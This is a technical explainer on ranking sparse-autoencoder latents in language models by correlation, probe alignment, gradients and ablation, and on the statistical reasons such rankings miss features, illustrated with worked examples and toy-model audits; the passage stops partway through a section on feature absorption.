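# Ranking a language model's internal features by linear association with its outputs, and what such rankings miss

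## How internal features are found and ranked

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which properties a neural network represents internally and which computations turn those properties into behaviour. Researchers who want to explain one behaviour of a language model, such as a refusal or a false answer, usually start by splitting the model's internal state into many thousands of candidate parts. They score each part by how closely it is associated with the behaviour, then examine the highest-scoring parts. Most scoring methods evaluate each part separately, and different methods measure different things, so a part can rank high under one method and low under another.

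### Activations, features and latents

A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out, a standard layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Both add their output to the running vector:

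hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attnₗ(hₗ₋₁) + MLPₗ(h′ₗ)

Here hₗ is the vector after layer l, and h′ₗ is the vector after that layer's attention module has added its output. The equation omits a normalisation step that rescales the vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call the numbers at any intermediate step the model's activations.

Single activation values are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers usually look for directions in the space of activations instead. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept corresponds to a fixed direction d, so the projection d·h measures how strongly the concept is present in the activation vector h, and adding d to h pushes the model towards the concept. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings, since models are known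 to represent some things non-linearly. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent more features than their activations have dimensions by letting the directions overlap slightly. If so, no choice of axes will separate all the features, and researchers have to look for more directions than the activation vector has dimensions.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train to find such a list. It rewrites each activation vector as

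h = Σᵢ zᵢdᵢ + b + ε

where the dᵢ are the directions in the SAE's dictionary, zᵢ says how much of direction i is present on this token, b is a constant vector and ε is whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct. An encoder computes the zᵢ from h, and training holds nearly all of them at zero. In the SAEs that the Qwen Team (2026) released as *Qwen-Scope*, for example, only the 50 or 100 largest values survive on any token.

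Each dictionary entry is a latent, and a latent "fires" on a token when its zᵢ is above zero. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses the word "latent" to distinguish these learned directions from the features that the language model itself is presumed to use. One latent may cover half of a feature or parts of two, and a feature may have no latent at all. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) reports that ε accounted for 1 to 15 per cent of the variance in the activations studied, and no ranking of latents can reveal what is in ε.

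### Scores from association across prompts

The scores that take the least compute need only a set of prompts with a label y for each, such as 1 if the behaviour occurred and 0 if it did not. A prompt has many tokens, so the researcher first reduces each latent's activations to one number per prompt: the maximum over all tokens, the sum, or the value on the last token. A latent that fires only on tokens excluded from this calculation scores zero, regardless of its effect on the output.

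The Pearson correlation, which Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) use in *CorrSteer* to pick latents for steering, is

rᵢ = Cov(zᵢ, y) / (SD(zᵢ) · SD(y))

with SD for the standard deviation. The difference of means is simpler still: the average of zᵢ over prompts with the behaviour, minus the average over prompts without it. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, use a normalised version on a reward model, a network that grades responses during the training of another model. They add up each latent's activation over preferred responses (a⁺) and over rejected ones (a⁻) and compute

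sᵢ = (aᵢ⁺ − aᵢ⁻) / (aᵢ⁺ + aᵢ⁻ + C)

where C is the average of a⁺ + a⁻ over all latents. It stops a latent that hardly ever fires from getting an extreme score by chance.

Correlation and difference of means are closely related. For a yes/no label that is positive for a share p of prompts, Cov(zᵢ, y) equals p(1 − p) times the difference of means. Dividing this covariance by the variance of zᵢ gives the slope of a straight-line fit of y on zᵢ. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, make the general point that, for a fixed latent and label, any of these numbers can be rescaled to give the slope. The rescaling differs from latent to latent, so the numbers can rank latents differently.

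Three other scores in this family drop the assumption of a straight line, at least in part. The firing-frequency contrast ignores how strongly a latent fires and counts only how often:

Δᵢ = P(zᵢ > 0 given y = 1) − P(zᵢ > 0 given y = 0)

The F1 score treats "the latent fired" as a prediction that the behaviour is present. Precision is the share of firings that are correct, recall is the share of positive prompts on which the latent fired, and F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall). The Qwen Team ranked latents by Δ on toxic and clean text, then called a new text toxic if any of the few top latents fired anywhere in it. That rule reached an F1 above 0.90 on English with no further training. Mutual information measures how much knowing zᵢ reduces uncertainty about y:

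I(zᵢ; y) = Σ p(z, y) · log [ p(z, y) / (p(z) p(y)) ]

with the sum running over all combinations of values.

An invented example shows how far the orderings can diverge. Suppose half of all prompts show the behaviour. Latent A always fires at strength 10, on 2 per cent of the prompts with the behaviour and none of those without it. Latent B always fires at strength 0.5, on 60 per cent of the prompts with the behaviour and 30 per cent of those without it.

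| Score | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.20 | 0.15 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Firing-frequency contrast | 0.02 | 0.30 |
| F1 | 0.04 | 0.63 |
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.01 | 0.07 |

Latent A never gives a false signal, yet four of the five scores put it well below B because it is rare.

Mutual information can detect relations that correlation cannot, such as when a latent's middle values are associated with the behaviour but its low and high values are not. But like F1, it compares one latent with one label. All five scores can miss a dependence that appears only when two latents are considered together.

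*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) lists four rules currently used to select features for steering: difference of means, difference in firing frequency, the overlap between the features chosen by both of those rules, and mutual information.

### Alignment with a probe

A linear probe is a classifier of the form w·h + c, which researchers fit to labelled activations, usually by logistic regression. Because the fit uses every dimension of h at once, a probe can find a direction that no single latent matches. To see which latents it relies on, one can put the SAE equation into the probe:

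w·h ≈ Σᵢ zᵢ (w·dᵢ) + constant

Each latent contributes its activation times the alignment w·dᵢ to the probe's output. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) ranks latents by the size of w·dᵢ alone, which needs no prompts once the probe exists.

A ranking that leaves out the activation can miss an important latent. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained a probe for "this word starts with S" on Gemma-2-2B. One latent was strongly aligned with the probe and looked like a detector for initial S, with an F1 of 0.81, but it did not fire on the word "short". A different latent, specific to "short", fired instead. Its cosine similarity with the probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction. Setting it to zero had by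 far the largest effect of any latent on the model's ability to name the first letter of "short". When they removed only the part of it that lay along the probe's direction, the effect disappeared.

A variant, the k-sparse probe, takes the latents' activations as its inputs. One way to build it is to fit a probe with a penalty that drives most weights to zero, then keep the k latents with the largest weights. This method compares latents jointly, but only as terms in a weighted sum.

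### Gradient scores

The methods described so far use the model as a source of data, while gradient scores also use its computation. They start from a number m that summarises the output. For subject–verb agreement, Marks and colleagues use the log-probability of "are" minus that of "is". After a forward pass, which is one ordinary run of the model, a backward pass gives the slope ∂m/∂zᵢ for every latent at once. This slope is how fast m would change if zᵢ moved slightly.

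Tiwari and colleagues average the size of this slope over prompts and call it sensitivity. Attribution patching multiplies the slope by the change of interest:

estimated effect = (∂m/∂zᵢ) · (zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

where zᵢ′ is the value on a contrasting prompt ("The teachers" in place of "The teacher"), or zero to estimate the effect of removing the latent. The two can rank latents quite differently, since a latent that never fires may have a steep slope and yet an estimated removal effect of exactly zero. A dearer version, integrated gradients, averages the slope over several points between the two values (ten, in the work of Marks and colleagues). All of them extrapolate from local slopes, and they go wrong where the output bends sharply.

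### Ablation, patching and steering

The direct way to learn what a latent does is to change it and run the rest of the model.

Ablation removes a feature's contribution to the activation. In the simplest form, the researcher replaces the contribution with zero by subtracting zᵢdᵢ from the activation, then lets the forward pass continue. Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, note that some projects instead insert the average over a dataset and others the value from another input, partly because zeros and averages can put the model in a state that no real text produces.

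Activation patching is the general form of that last option. The researcher runs the model on one prompt, overwrites one activation with its value from a second prompt, and records the exact change in m. Attribution patching estimates this change.

Steering adds a direction d to the model's hidden state h, giving h′ = h + αd, where α sets the strength. The Qwen Team made a model continue a modern Chinese story in a classical style by adding the direction of a classical-Chinese latent. Steering can show the effect of such a latent even on a prompt where it is inactive, whereas ablating it there would change nothing.

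### Reading a concept and driving a behaviour

Association scores and probes establish that a concept can be read from the activations, while interventions establish that the concept, as represented there, drives what the model does. Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a minimal example in which the activation consists of two numbers that are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first number predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but changing that number alone has no effect. Prompts alone could never reveal this, because the two numbers never differ in ordinary text.

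The distinction matters when choosing latents. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, compute an "output score", which compares a latent's effect on the model's predictions with the tokens its direction should promote. Steering worked better after they filtered out latents with low scores. After each ablation, Tiwari and colleagues record both how often the model's answer flips and how far the probe's reading shifts. Ablating a latent can change either one while hardly affecting the other.

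### Why researchers rank before they test

Interventions give the answer, but the number of latents makes it hard to rely on them alone. The dictionaries that McDougall and colleagues released for Google's Gemma 3 models each hold from 16,000 to about a million latents. *Qwen-Scope* has a separate dictionary for every layer, so its 27-billion-parameter model has 64 dictionaries of 80,000 latents, or about five million in total.

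An exact test takes one forward pass per latent per prompt. Latents that are inactive on a prompt can be skipped, but many remain. In Gemma-2-2B, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), between about 10,700 and 31,100 latents per example differ between a prompt and its altered counterpart. Patching each one over a thousand examples would take between 11 and 31 million forward passes. For the same examples, attribution patching takes 3,000 passes (two forward and one backward per example), and a correlation takes 1,000. Testing pairs of latents exactly would take far more, since 10,700 latents form 57 million pairs on a single example.

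Determining what each latent represents takes additional work. Shi and colleagues ranked 16,384 latents by contrast score, used the language model GPT-4o to rate the top of the list for relevance to safety, and kept 32.

### Misses and false alarms

A miss is a feature that affects the behaviour, according to a stated test, but falls below a ranking's cut-off. The test is nearly always run on latents, which stand in for features. A false alarm is a latent above the cut-off that has no appreciable effect. Guo and colleagues show both on one prompt, "In Turkey, people commonly speak", which Gemma-2-9B completes with "Turkish" at a probability of 0.349. Ablating the latent that an association-based importance statistic ranked first barely changed that probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403. With a cut-off at ten, the top latent is a false alarm and the 23rd is a miss.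 They picked the example after the fact to illustrate the point, so it isn't evidence of how common such cases are.

Whether a ranking has missed a feature depends on the test used to decide which features matter. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider a component C that is active if either A or B is. Corrupting A alone in a normal run has no effect, because B still keeps C active, and the same is true of corrupting B alone. A ranking that leaves out both A and B therefore has no misses if the test ablates them one at a time, but two if it ablates them together, because the output then changes. The result also depends on the direction of patching. If C needs both A and B, corrupting either one in a normal run shows its importance, but restoring only one in a corrupted run has no effect.

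Judging latents by steering gives different results again, since latents that are inactive on the test prompts can still count as useful. Liu and colleagues measured steering success with a cut-off of 100 latents. They kept the top 50, filled the other 50 places at random from ranks 51 to 150, and repeated the draw 32 times. Some of the random sets steered Gemma-2-2B better than the original top 100, so by this test the cut-off had excluded useful latents. However, the test measures whole sets, so it does not identify which latents were responsible for the improvement.

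A miss rate therefore means little unless it is reported with the intervention, the prompts, the smallest effect counted and whether latents were changed singly or in groups. Misses are also harder to notice than false alarms. Ablating the top-ranked latents reveals the false alarms among them, and *CorrSteer* and similar methods include a check of this kind. The check does not test latents below the cut-off, so every reported latent can pass even when the search has missed most of what drives the behaviour.

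## When a correlation ranking must miss a feature

Some misses happen because there are too few prompts, and the feature's real correlation with the output is so weak that irrelevant latents match it by chance. Other misses would remain even with unlimited data, because the feature's true correlation is zero or smaller than that of many latents with no effect on the output. Examples with two features can show most of this. In these examples, Y is the output, an "on/off" feature is either 1 or 0, and its firing rate is the share of prompts on which it is on. The correlations are exact, not sample estimates.

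### Effects that change sign

The word "good" normally makes a sentence more positive, but after "not" it does the opposite. Let X be a feature of this kind, and let S be +1 where X pushes the output up and −1 where it pushes the output down, so that Y = S·X. If S is independent of X, then

Cov(X, Y) = E[S·X²] − E[X]·E[S·X] = E[S]·Var(X)

When S takes its two values equally often, E[S] is zero and so is the correlation between X and the output, even though X changes the output on every prompt where it is active. The correlation is not zero when S is unbalanced. For example, if X has mean zero and S is +1 on 60 per cent of prompts, the correlation is 0.2.

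The gate S can rank near the top while X, the feature it controls, ranks at the bottom. If X is an on/off feature with firing rate p and the gate is balanced, the correlation between S and Y is √p, or 0.71 when X fires on half of all prompts. Averaging the signed effects of interventions also misses X, because removing X changes the output by −S·X, which averages to zero. Averaging the absolute size of the change avoids the problem.

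### AND and XOR

Now let A and B be independent on/off features, each with firing rate p, and suppose the behaviour occurs only when both are on, so Y = A·B. Since A·Y is the same as Y, E[A·Y] = p², and

Cov(A, Y) = p² − p·p² = p²(1 − p)

Var(A) = p(1 − p)

Var(Y) = p²(1 − p²)

Corr(A, Y) = √(p / (1 + p))

Under XOR ("one or the other but not both"), Y = A + B − 2AB. Here E[A·Y] is the chance that A is on and B is off, p(1 − p), while E[Y] = 2p(1 − p), so

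Cov(A, Y) = p(1 − p) − p·2p(1 − p) = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p)

This is zero only at p = 0.5 (leaving aside features that are always on or always off). The two rules respond to sparsity in opposite ways:

| Firing rate of A and B | Correlation of A with "A and B" | Correlation of A with "A xor B" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.71 |

Correlation easily detects an XOR between sparse features, even though XOR is the textbook example of a relation it misses. Two rare features hardly ever coincide, so "one but not both" is nearly the same as "either". If features A and B fire independently at rates a and b, the covariance of A with the XOR is a(1 − a)(1 − 2b), which vanishes only if B fires half the time. Few latents fire that often. In the *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries, where at most 100 of about 80,000 latents are active on a token, the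 average latent fires on roughly 0.1 per cent of tokens. Pooling over a prompt raises the rate, though. A latent that fires on one token in a thousand, independently each time, will fire at least once in about half of all 700-token prompts, so a correlation computed over whole prompts can still miss an XOR.

AND is the harder case for sparse latents. When A and B fire at different rates, the correlation of A with the output is √(b(1 − a) / (1 − ab)), which depends mostly on how often B fires. If A fires on half of all prompts and B on 1 per cent, A scores 0.07 and B scores 0.71, although the behaviour occurs only when both fire.

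Researchers can often fix this by collecting equal numbers of prompts with and without the behaviour. If both features have a firing rate of 1 per cent in ordinary text, A will then be on in every positive prompt and in about 1 per cent of the negative ones, which gives a correlation of 0.99. But this works only if the conjunction is the main cause of the behaviour. If it accounts for only one positive prompt in a hundred and the other causes are unrelated to A, the correlation drops to 0.04, even in the balanced set. With 1,000 prompts, an unrelated latent's measured correlation typically differs from zero by about 0.03, so some 3,000 latents in a dictionary of 16,384 would score at least as high as A by chance. For sparse latents, exact cancellation is therefore a special case, and the usual problem is a real correlation that is too weak to distinguish from noise in a ranking.

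### Features that hide each other

Correlation can also fail when every effect is a plain sum. Suppose that a latent W for weapons makes a model more likely to refuse and a latent H for historical discussion makes it less likely to, and that the two often fire together. Scale both to a standard deviation of 1, let their correlation be 0.5, and let the refusal score be Y = 2W − H. Then

Cov(H, Y) = 2 × 0.5 − 1 = 0

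Prompts about history tend to be about weapons too, and the two effects cancel. Statisticians call H a suppressed variable or a suppressor. A regression of Y on both latents recovers the true weights, 2 and −1, because it compares prompts that differ in H but have the same W.

Dutta and Roy (2017), in *A note on marginal correlation based screening*, measured how often the ranking fails in a similar case. Their features have a correlation of 1/4 between neighbours and 1/16 between x₁ and x₃, and the output is −0.8x₁ + 12.8x₃ plus noise. The covariance of x₁ with the output is −0.8 + 12.8/16 = 0, while x₂, which has no effect on the output, has a covariance of 3 because it is correlated with x₃. They ranked the features by correlation, kept the top half, and repeated this 100 times at each of several sample sizes. They lost x₁ in 44 to 62 per cent of runs, about as often as if they had chosen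 features at random, and larger samples did not help.

Their other example is more worrying for anyone ranking latents, because the important features do have non-zero correlations with the output. Every pair of features has a correlation of 0.1. One feature has a large positive coefficient (about 53) and four have small negative ones (about −3.3). Each of the four has a covariance of 1 with the output, but every irrelevant feature has a covariance of 4 because it is correlated with the dominant feature. With 1,000 observations and 2,000 features, each of the four fell outside the top 1,000 in at least 96 per cent of runs. One strong feature that is weakly correlated with many others can thus push features that contribute to the output below many that do not.

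Joint regression does not solve the problem of interactions. The weights in a linear regression depend only on the features' covariances with each other and with the output. In a balanced XOR of two independent features, the covariance between the two features and the covariance of each with the output are zero, so both weights are zero with any amount of data. Linear probes and k-sparse probes on the same features fail in the same way. Adding the product A·B as an input would let the regression fit the XOR, but the researcher has to know which product to add. The exception is a model that has already computed the XOR and stored it along its own direction, which then correlates with the output like any other feature.

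### When the ranking is safe

Fan and Lv (2008), in *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space*, give conditions under which a correlation ranking is very likely to keep every important feature. They assume that the output is a weighted sum, Y = Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ plus noise, in which only a few features, the important ones, have nonzero weights βᵢ. Their method ranks features by absolute correlation with Y and keeps the top d, where d is smaller than the number of observations n. They proved that, under their conditions, the chance of keeping every important feature approaches 1 as n grows, even if the number of features grows exponentially with a power of n.

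The proof rests on a minimum signal for every important feature:

|βᵢ| ≥ c₂ / n^κ and |Cov(Y, xᵢ) / βᵢ| ≥ c₃

with c₂ and c₃ positive constants and κ the rate at which the smallest weight may shrink. Multiplying the two gives a floor under the covariance of each important feature with the output. If the important features are uncorrelated with one another, the ratio in the second part is exactly 1, and the condition only rules out very small weights. For a suppressed feature the ratio can be zero. Fan and Lv are open about this: the condition excludes any variable that matters jointly but has no correlation of its own. So the theorem assumes away the misses that concern a safety researcher. It also excludes strong collinearity and requires a symmetric distribution of the kind that normally distributed data have. SAE latents, which are zero on nearly every token and never negative, don't have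 such a distribution. The method carries over to latents but the guarantee does not.

Fan and Lv also simulated a case that breaks the condition, with three features of weight 5 and a fourth whose negative weight made its correlation with the output exactly zero. With 1,000 features and up to 70 observations, the ranking never kept all four in 200 runs. Neither did the lasso, a regression with a penalty that sets most weights to zero, so a joint method can also fail when features far outnumber observations. An iterative version of the ranking kept all four every time. It fits a regression to the features found so far, subtracts the prediction from Y, and ranks the remaining features by their correlation with the remainder. Once the first three were in the model, the fourth had a detectable correlation with the remainder. This procedure would still miss the features in a balanced XOR, since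 subtracting a linear prediction leaves their correlations at zero.

Chang and Chen (2025), in *Variable Selection Using Relative Importance Rankings*, reran these cases, scoring each feature by its share of a joint regression's fit. With 100 observations and 1,000 features, their scores beat correlation when there were suppressed features, but no method recovered the true set perfectly. The better scores take on the order of n²p operations for n observations and p features, while correlation takes on the order of np.

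How much a missed feature matters depends on the goal. Geneticists often rank genes by correlation too, and Fan and Lv (2009) warn in *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* that choosing genes by two-sample tests amounts to such a ranking and can miss important ones. But when Chang and Chen predicted leukaemia type, genes chosen by correlation gave a balanced accuracy of 0.91, compared with 0.93 for genes chosen by their own score. For brain tumour grade, both methods gave 0.81. Correlated genes can substitute for each other in predicting a disease but not in explaining what causes it, and searching for the latents behind a behaviour is closer to explaining than to predicting.

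### How much one-at-a-time scores leave out

Engineers who study simulations have a standard way to express how much of an output comes from inputs acting alone. Sobol indices divide the variance of the output into shares. With independent inputs, as set out in *Density modification based reliability sensitivity analysis* (2012), the first-order share of input i and the interaction share of inputs i and j are

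Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y)

Sᵢⱼ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ]) / Var(Y) − Sᵢ − Sⱼ

*Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022) describes an input's first-order share as the expected drop in the output's variance when that input is fixed. The input's total share is its first-order share plus the shares of all interactions that involve it. According to *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects* (2021), a large gap between the two indicates strong interactions.

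For the AND of two on/off features, A and B, each feature's first-order share is its squared correlation with the output, p/(1 + p), and the interaction has the remaining (1 − p)/(1 + p). At p = 0.5, A, B and the interaction have a third each. At p = 0.01, A and B have 1 per cent each and the interaction has 98 per cent, so A's total share, which includes the interaction, is 99 per cent. For XOR, the interaction share is 100 per cent at p = 0.5 and only 2 per cent at p = 0.01.

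For any input, the squared correlation is at most the first-order share, which is at most the total. These two gaps have different remedies. A feature that acts through a threshold shows the first gap. Let X be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and let the behaviour occur exactly when X exceeds 2. X alone determines the output, so its first-order share is 1, but its correlation with the output is only 0.36, which gives a squared correlation of 0.13. If the behaviour instead occurs when X is above 2 or below −2, the correlation is zero and the first-order share is still 1. Mutual information, or any other score that allows for curves and steps, will detect the dependence in both cases without considering a second feature.

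A score computed from one feature and the output cannot detect a balanced XOR, in which the behaviour Y occurs when exactly one of features A and B is on. Y occurs on half the prompts whether A is on or off, so it is statistically independent of A, and every measure of association between the two is zero, even though A and B together completely determine Y.

If the sign-flipping feature X is either on or off and its gate is balanced, the average output is zero in both states, so correlation and the first-order share are both zero. But the output is always 0 when X is off and either +1 or −1 when X is on. Mutual information detects this difference in spread, as long as the researcher recorded a graded output, such as a difference in log-probabilities, and did not average away the variation.

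Sobol shares are hard to measure on a language model. With d inputs there are 2ᵈ − 1 shares, and *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) advises against estimating those for interactions among more than two inputs. One can estimate an input's total share without listing its interactions, but the usual sampling schemes vary one input while holding the others fixed, which for latents means intervening on the model. Latents that fire together are also not independent, so the output's variance no longer divides cleanly into separate shares. Interactions can also be small. In the flood model that the review uses as its example, the first-order and total shares for one output were almost equal.

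### Searching for interactions directly

A common shortcut is to look for interactions only among features that already rank high individually. Fan, Kong and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Interaction Pursuit with Feature Screening and Selection* by simulating outputs that depended on the product x₁x₅ along with some separate effects. They used 2,000 or 5,000 normally distributed features and 200 or 300 observations. A correlation ranking kept the pair in every run when x₁ and x₅ each had a separate effect, in 7 to 17 per cent of runs when only x₁ had a separate effect, and in 1 to 4 per cent when neither did.

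Their alternative, Interaction Pursuit, ranks features by the correlation between the square of the feature and the square of the output. Take Y = x₁x₂ with independent standard normal features. The correlation of x₁ with Y is zero, but a large x₁, positive or negative, makes Y more spread out, and

Cov(x₁², Y²) = E[x₁⁴]·E[x₂²] − E[x₁²]·E[x₁²x₂²] = 3 − 1 = 2

An irrelevant feature scores zero. The method keeps the highest-scoring features and only then forms pairs, so the first pass needs one score per feature. When the output consisted of two products of features plus noise, and no feature had a separate effect, the method kept both pairs in 59 to 65 per cent of runs, while correlation never did. Distance correlation, a nonlinear measure that is zero only for fully independent quantities, kept both in 1 to 3 per cent. It can detect such features in principle, but the signal was too weak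 with a few hundred observations.

Interaction Pursuit also has a minimum-signal condition, but on the squares, and it requires each feature's square to vary. A balanced on/off feature fails this second requirement because its standardised values are +1 and −1, which both square to 1. More generally, squaring a two-valued quantity just relabels its values, so for an on/off latent and a yes/no label the squared score is no better than plain correlation. The method helps where the output is graded, but Fan and colleagues acknowledge that it can still miss interactions whose variables show no signal individually.

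The other approach is to score every pair. Reese, Dai and Fu (2018), in *Strong Sure Screening of Ultra-high Dimensional Categorical Data*, use the three-way joint cumulant, which extends covariance to three quantities:

R = |E[(A − E[A])(B − E[B])(Y − E[Y])]| / (SD(A)·SD(B)·SD(Y))

For a balanced XOR, R is 1. For AND it is √((1 − p)/(1 + p)), which rises from 0.58 at p = 0.5 to 0.99 at p = 0.01, while each feature's own score falls to 0.10. In their first simulation, the output was the AND of two balanced features among 1,000, and the correct pair ranked first in all 100 runs. A rival method, which depends on finding individual effects first, gave the pair a median rank of 1,306. But the test is easier than it looks, because at p = 0.5 each feature has a correlation of 0.58 with the output. With their 200 observations, an ordinary ranking would almost certainly have put both features at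 the top.

The guarantee assumes that every true pair has a non-zero cumulant. For the method to recover exactly the true pairs, all other pairs must also have a cumulant of zero. Latents that fire together violate this second assumption. Suppose latents A and B each fire 1 per cent of the time and have a correlation of 0.2, but the output depends only on A. The pair then gets an R of about 2, twice the score of a genuine AND of latents with the same firing rates. A search over latents would have to subtract each latent's separate effect first, or its results would fill up with pairs that only co-occur. Pair scores also miss interactions that need three features, such as a balanced rule under which the behaviour occurs when an odd number of them are on.

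A dictionary of 16,384 latents contains about 134 million pairs (16,384 × 16,383 / 2). Scoring them all from recorded activations on 1,000 prompts takes about 134 billion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Ablating them all would take about 134 million forward passes for each prompt. Data limits scoring more than computation does, because two independent latents that each fire on 1 per cent of prompts fire together on only one prompt in 10,000. In a sample of 1,000 prompts, about nine in ten such pairs would never fire together.

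## Tests on models whose true features are known

Nobody has a complete list of the features that matter in a language model, so researchers can't count exactly how many of them a ranking misses. To get an exact count, they usually build a small model, or generate artificial activations, from features they choose in advance.

### An audit of a toy model of superposition

Superposition, the storing of more features in an activation vector than it has dimensions, works because most features are off most of the time. Two features with overlapping directions interfere only when both are on, so a model loses little from the overlap if each is rare. In the extreme case, it can store two features on a single axis, one as positive values and the other as negative.

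Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained a small network to squeeze 32 features through 8 dimensions and then reconstruct them:

h = Wx

x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each entry of x is the value of one feature. The value is zero 95 per cent of the time and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. Column i of W is the direction of feature i, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Training gave later features less weight. The network dropped the ten features with the least weight and represented the other 22 well, so a perfect search would find 22 features.

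Bal then trained SAEs with 128 latents on h. A good one let 4 latents fire at a time, and a deliberately degraded one let 13 fire, although on average fewer than two features are on. Bal matched each of the 22 features to the latent whose direction had the highest absolute cosine similarity to it. To test each match, Bal switched on that feature alone, set the matched latent to zero, and divided the drop in the feature's output by the average change in all the other outputs. Bal calls this ratio the ablation specificity, and a value near 1 means that the latent has no special connection to its feature.

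The median specificity was 168.8 for the good SAE and exactly 0 for the degraded one. In the degraded SAE, 17 of the 22 matched latents never fired in 500 inputs containing only their feature, so ablating them had no effect. Two of the 22 also never fired in the good SAE, despite cosine similarities above 0.9999. Across both SAEs, the correlation between cosine similarity and the logarithm of specificity was r = 0.657, so a well-matched direction is evidence of an effect but leaves more than half of the variation in log specificity unexplained.

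The figure of 17 needs care. Bal's abstract presents these latents as having passed a standard recovery test, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90, but only one of them did. The rest were poor matches that the usual cut-off would have excluded. The number also changed a great deal when Bal retrained both SAEs with a fully repeatable procedure:

| | Good SAE | Degraded SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Original run: matched latents that never fired | 2 of 22 | 17 of 22 |
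| Original run: median specificity | 168.8 | 0 |
| Repeat: features matched at 0.90 or above | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Repeat: latents among these that never fired | 2 | 3 |
| Repeat: median specificity | 133.8 | 68.3 |
| Repeat: correlation of cosine with log specificity | 0.86 | 0.47 |

The result for the good SAE's two silent latents is more robust, and all five silent latents in the repeat have the same explanation. For example, the network had stored features 1 and 8 in opposite directions. One latent's direction was almost identical to feature 1's and almost exactly opposite to feature 8's. Because latents cannot take negative values, it fired on every input with feature 1 and on none with feature 8. Ablating it did not affect feature 8, but steering in reverse along its direction raised feature 8's output with a specificity of 310. In a search for feature 8, a ranking by association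 or an ablation test would miss this latent, while a ranking by the absolute value of its alignment with a probe would put it near the top.

Bal concludes that the SAE had learned one latent for the shared axis, but the matching rule leaves some doubt because it ignores sign. It would pick the reversed latent even if a second latent pointed the right way but was slightly less aligned with the axis. The SAE needs a latent pointing the right way to reconstruct feature 8 on its own. The count therefore establishes that the best-matching latent was inactive, but not that the whole dictionary had lost the feature.

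Bal also tried the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts defined by short sets of prompts. Only seven had a latent with a cosine similarity of 0.5 or more, and one of those latents never fired, which leaves too few to estimate a rate. Because the audit switches features on one at a time, it could not have found an interaction between them in either setting.

### Counts from larger sets of known features

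In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction, with about 20 active at a time. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and the correct level of sparsity. When every feature fired equally often, a TopK SAE, which keeps a fixed number of latents on each input, recovered 99.9 per cent of the features. A BatchTopK SAE, which fixes only the average number over a batch, recovered 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67 per cent of the variance in the activations.

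They then made the firing rates uneven, as they are in language models, ranging from about three in a million to 6 per cent. TopK's recovery fell to 43 per cent, and the other three types of SAE recovered 7 to 9 per cent. Nearly all the features they recovered were among the most frequent. For these three types, more than 2,900 features had no close match in the dictionary, so no ranking of latents could have included them.

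*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds correlations between features and a hierarchy in which some features fire only when a more general one does. The standard test has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, but the SAEs have only 4,096 latents because, they reason, real dictionaries are also smaller than the number of features in the model. None of the five types of SAE they trained scored perfectly. They describe the benchmark as a lower-bound test, because a method that fails when every feature is a linear direction by construction is unlikely to work on a real model. Success would be much weaker evidence, because real features may not be so simple.

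These experiments give exact counts of missed features, but the counts apply only to the artificial systems tested. Changing only the firing rates cut TopK's recovery from nearly all features to less than half, and nobody knows the true firing rates in a large model. The counts also depend on the rule used to match latents with features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) describes two such rules. One pairs latents with features by direction, and the other checks whether a latent fires when its feature does. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, the two rules give their best scores at different levels of sparsity. A recovery rate of 9 per cent in a toy system is therefore not an estimate of the rate in a language model. The mechanism behind a failure does carry over, and researchers can look for it in real dictionaries.

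### Absorption and hedging

Two such mechanisms can hide a feature before any ranking starts. In absorption, a specific latent fires in place of a general latent on some inputs. This is why Gemma-2-2B's "starts with S" latent did not fire on the word "short". Chanin and colleagues reproduced the effect with four known features and four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE learned each one perfectly. They then changed one feature, the child, so that it fired only when another, the parent, did. The parent fired on 25 per cent of inputs and the child on 5 per cent.

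The parent's latent now stopped firing whenever the child was on, and the child's latent pointed along the sum of both directions. The reconstruction was as good as before, but one latent fired instead of two, so the sparsity penalty was smaller. Chanin and colleagues prove that this absorption lowers the training loss in this set-up.

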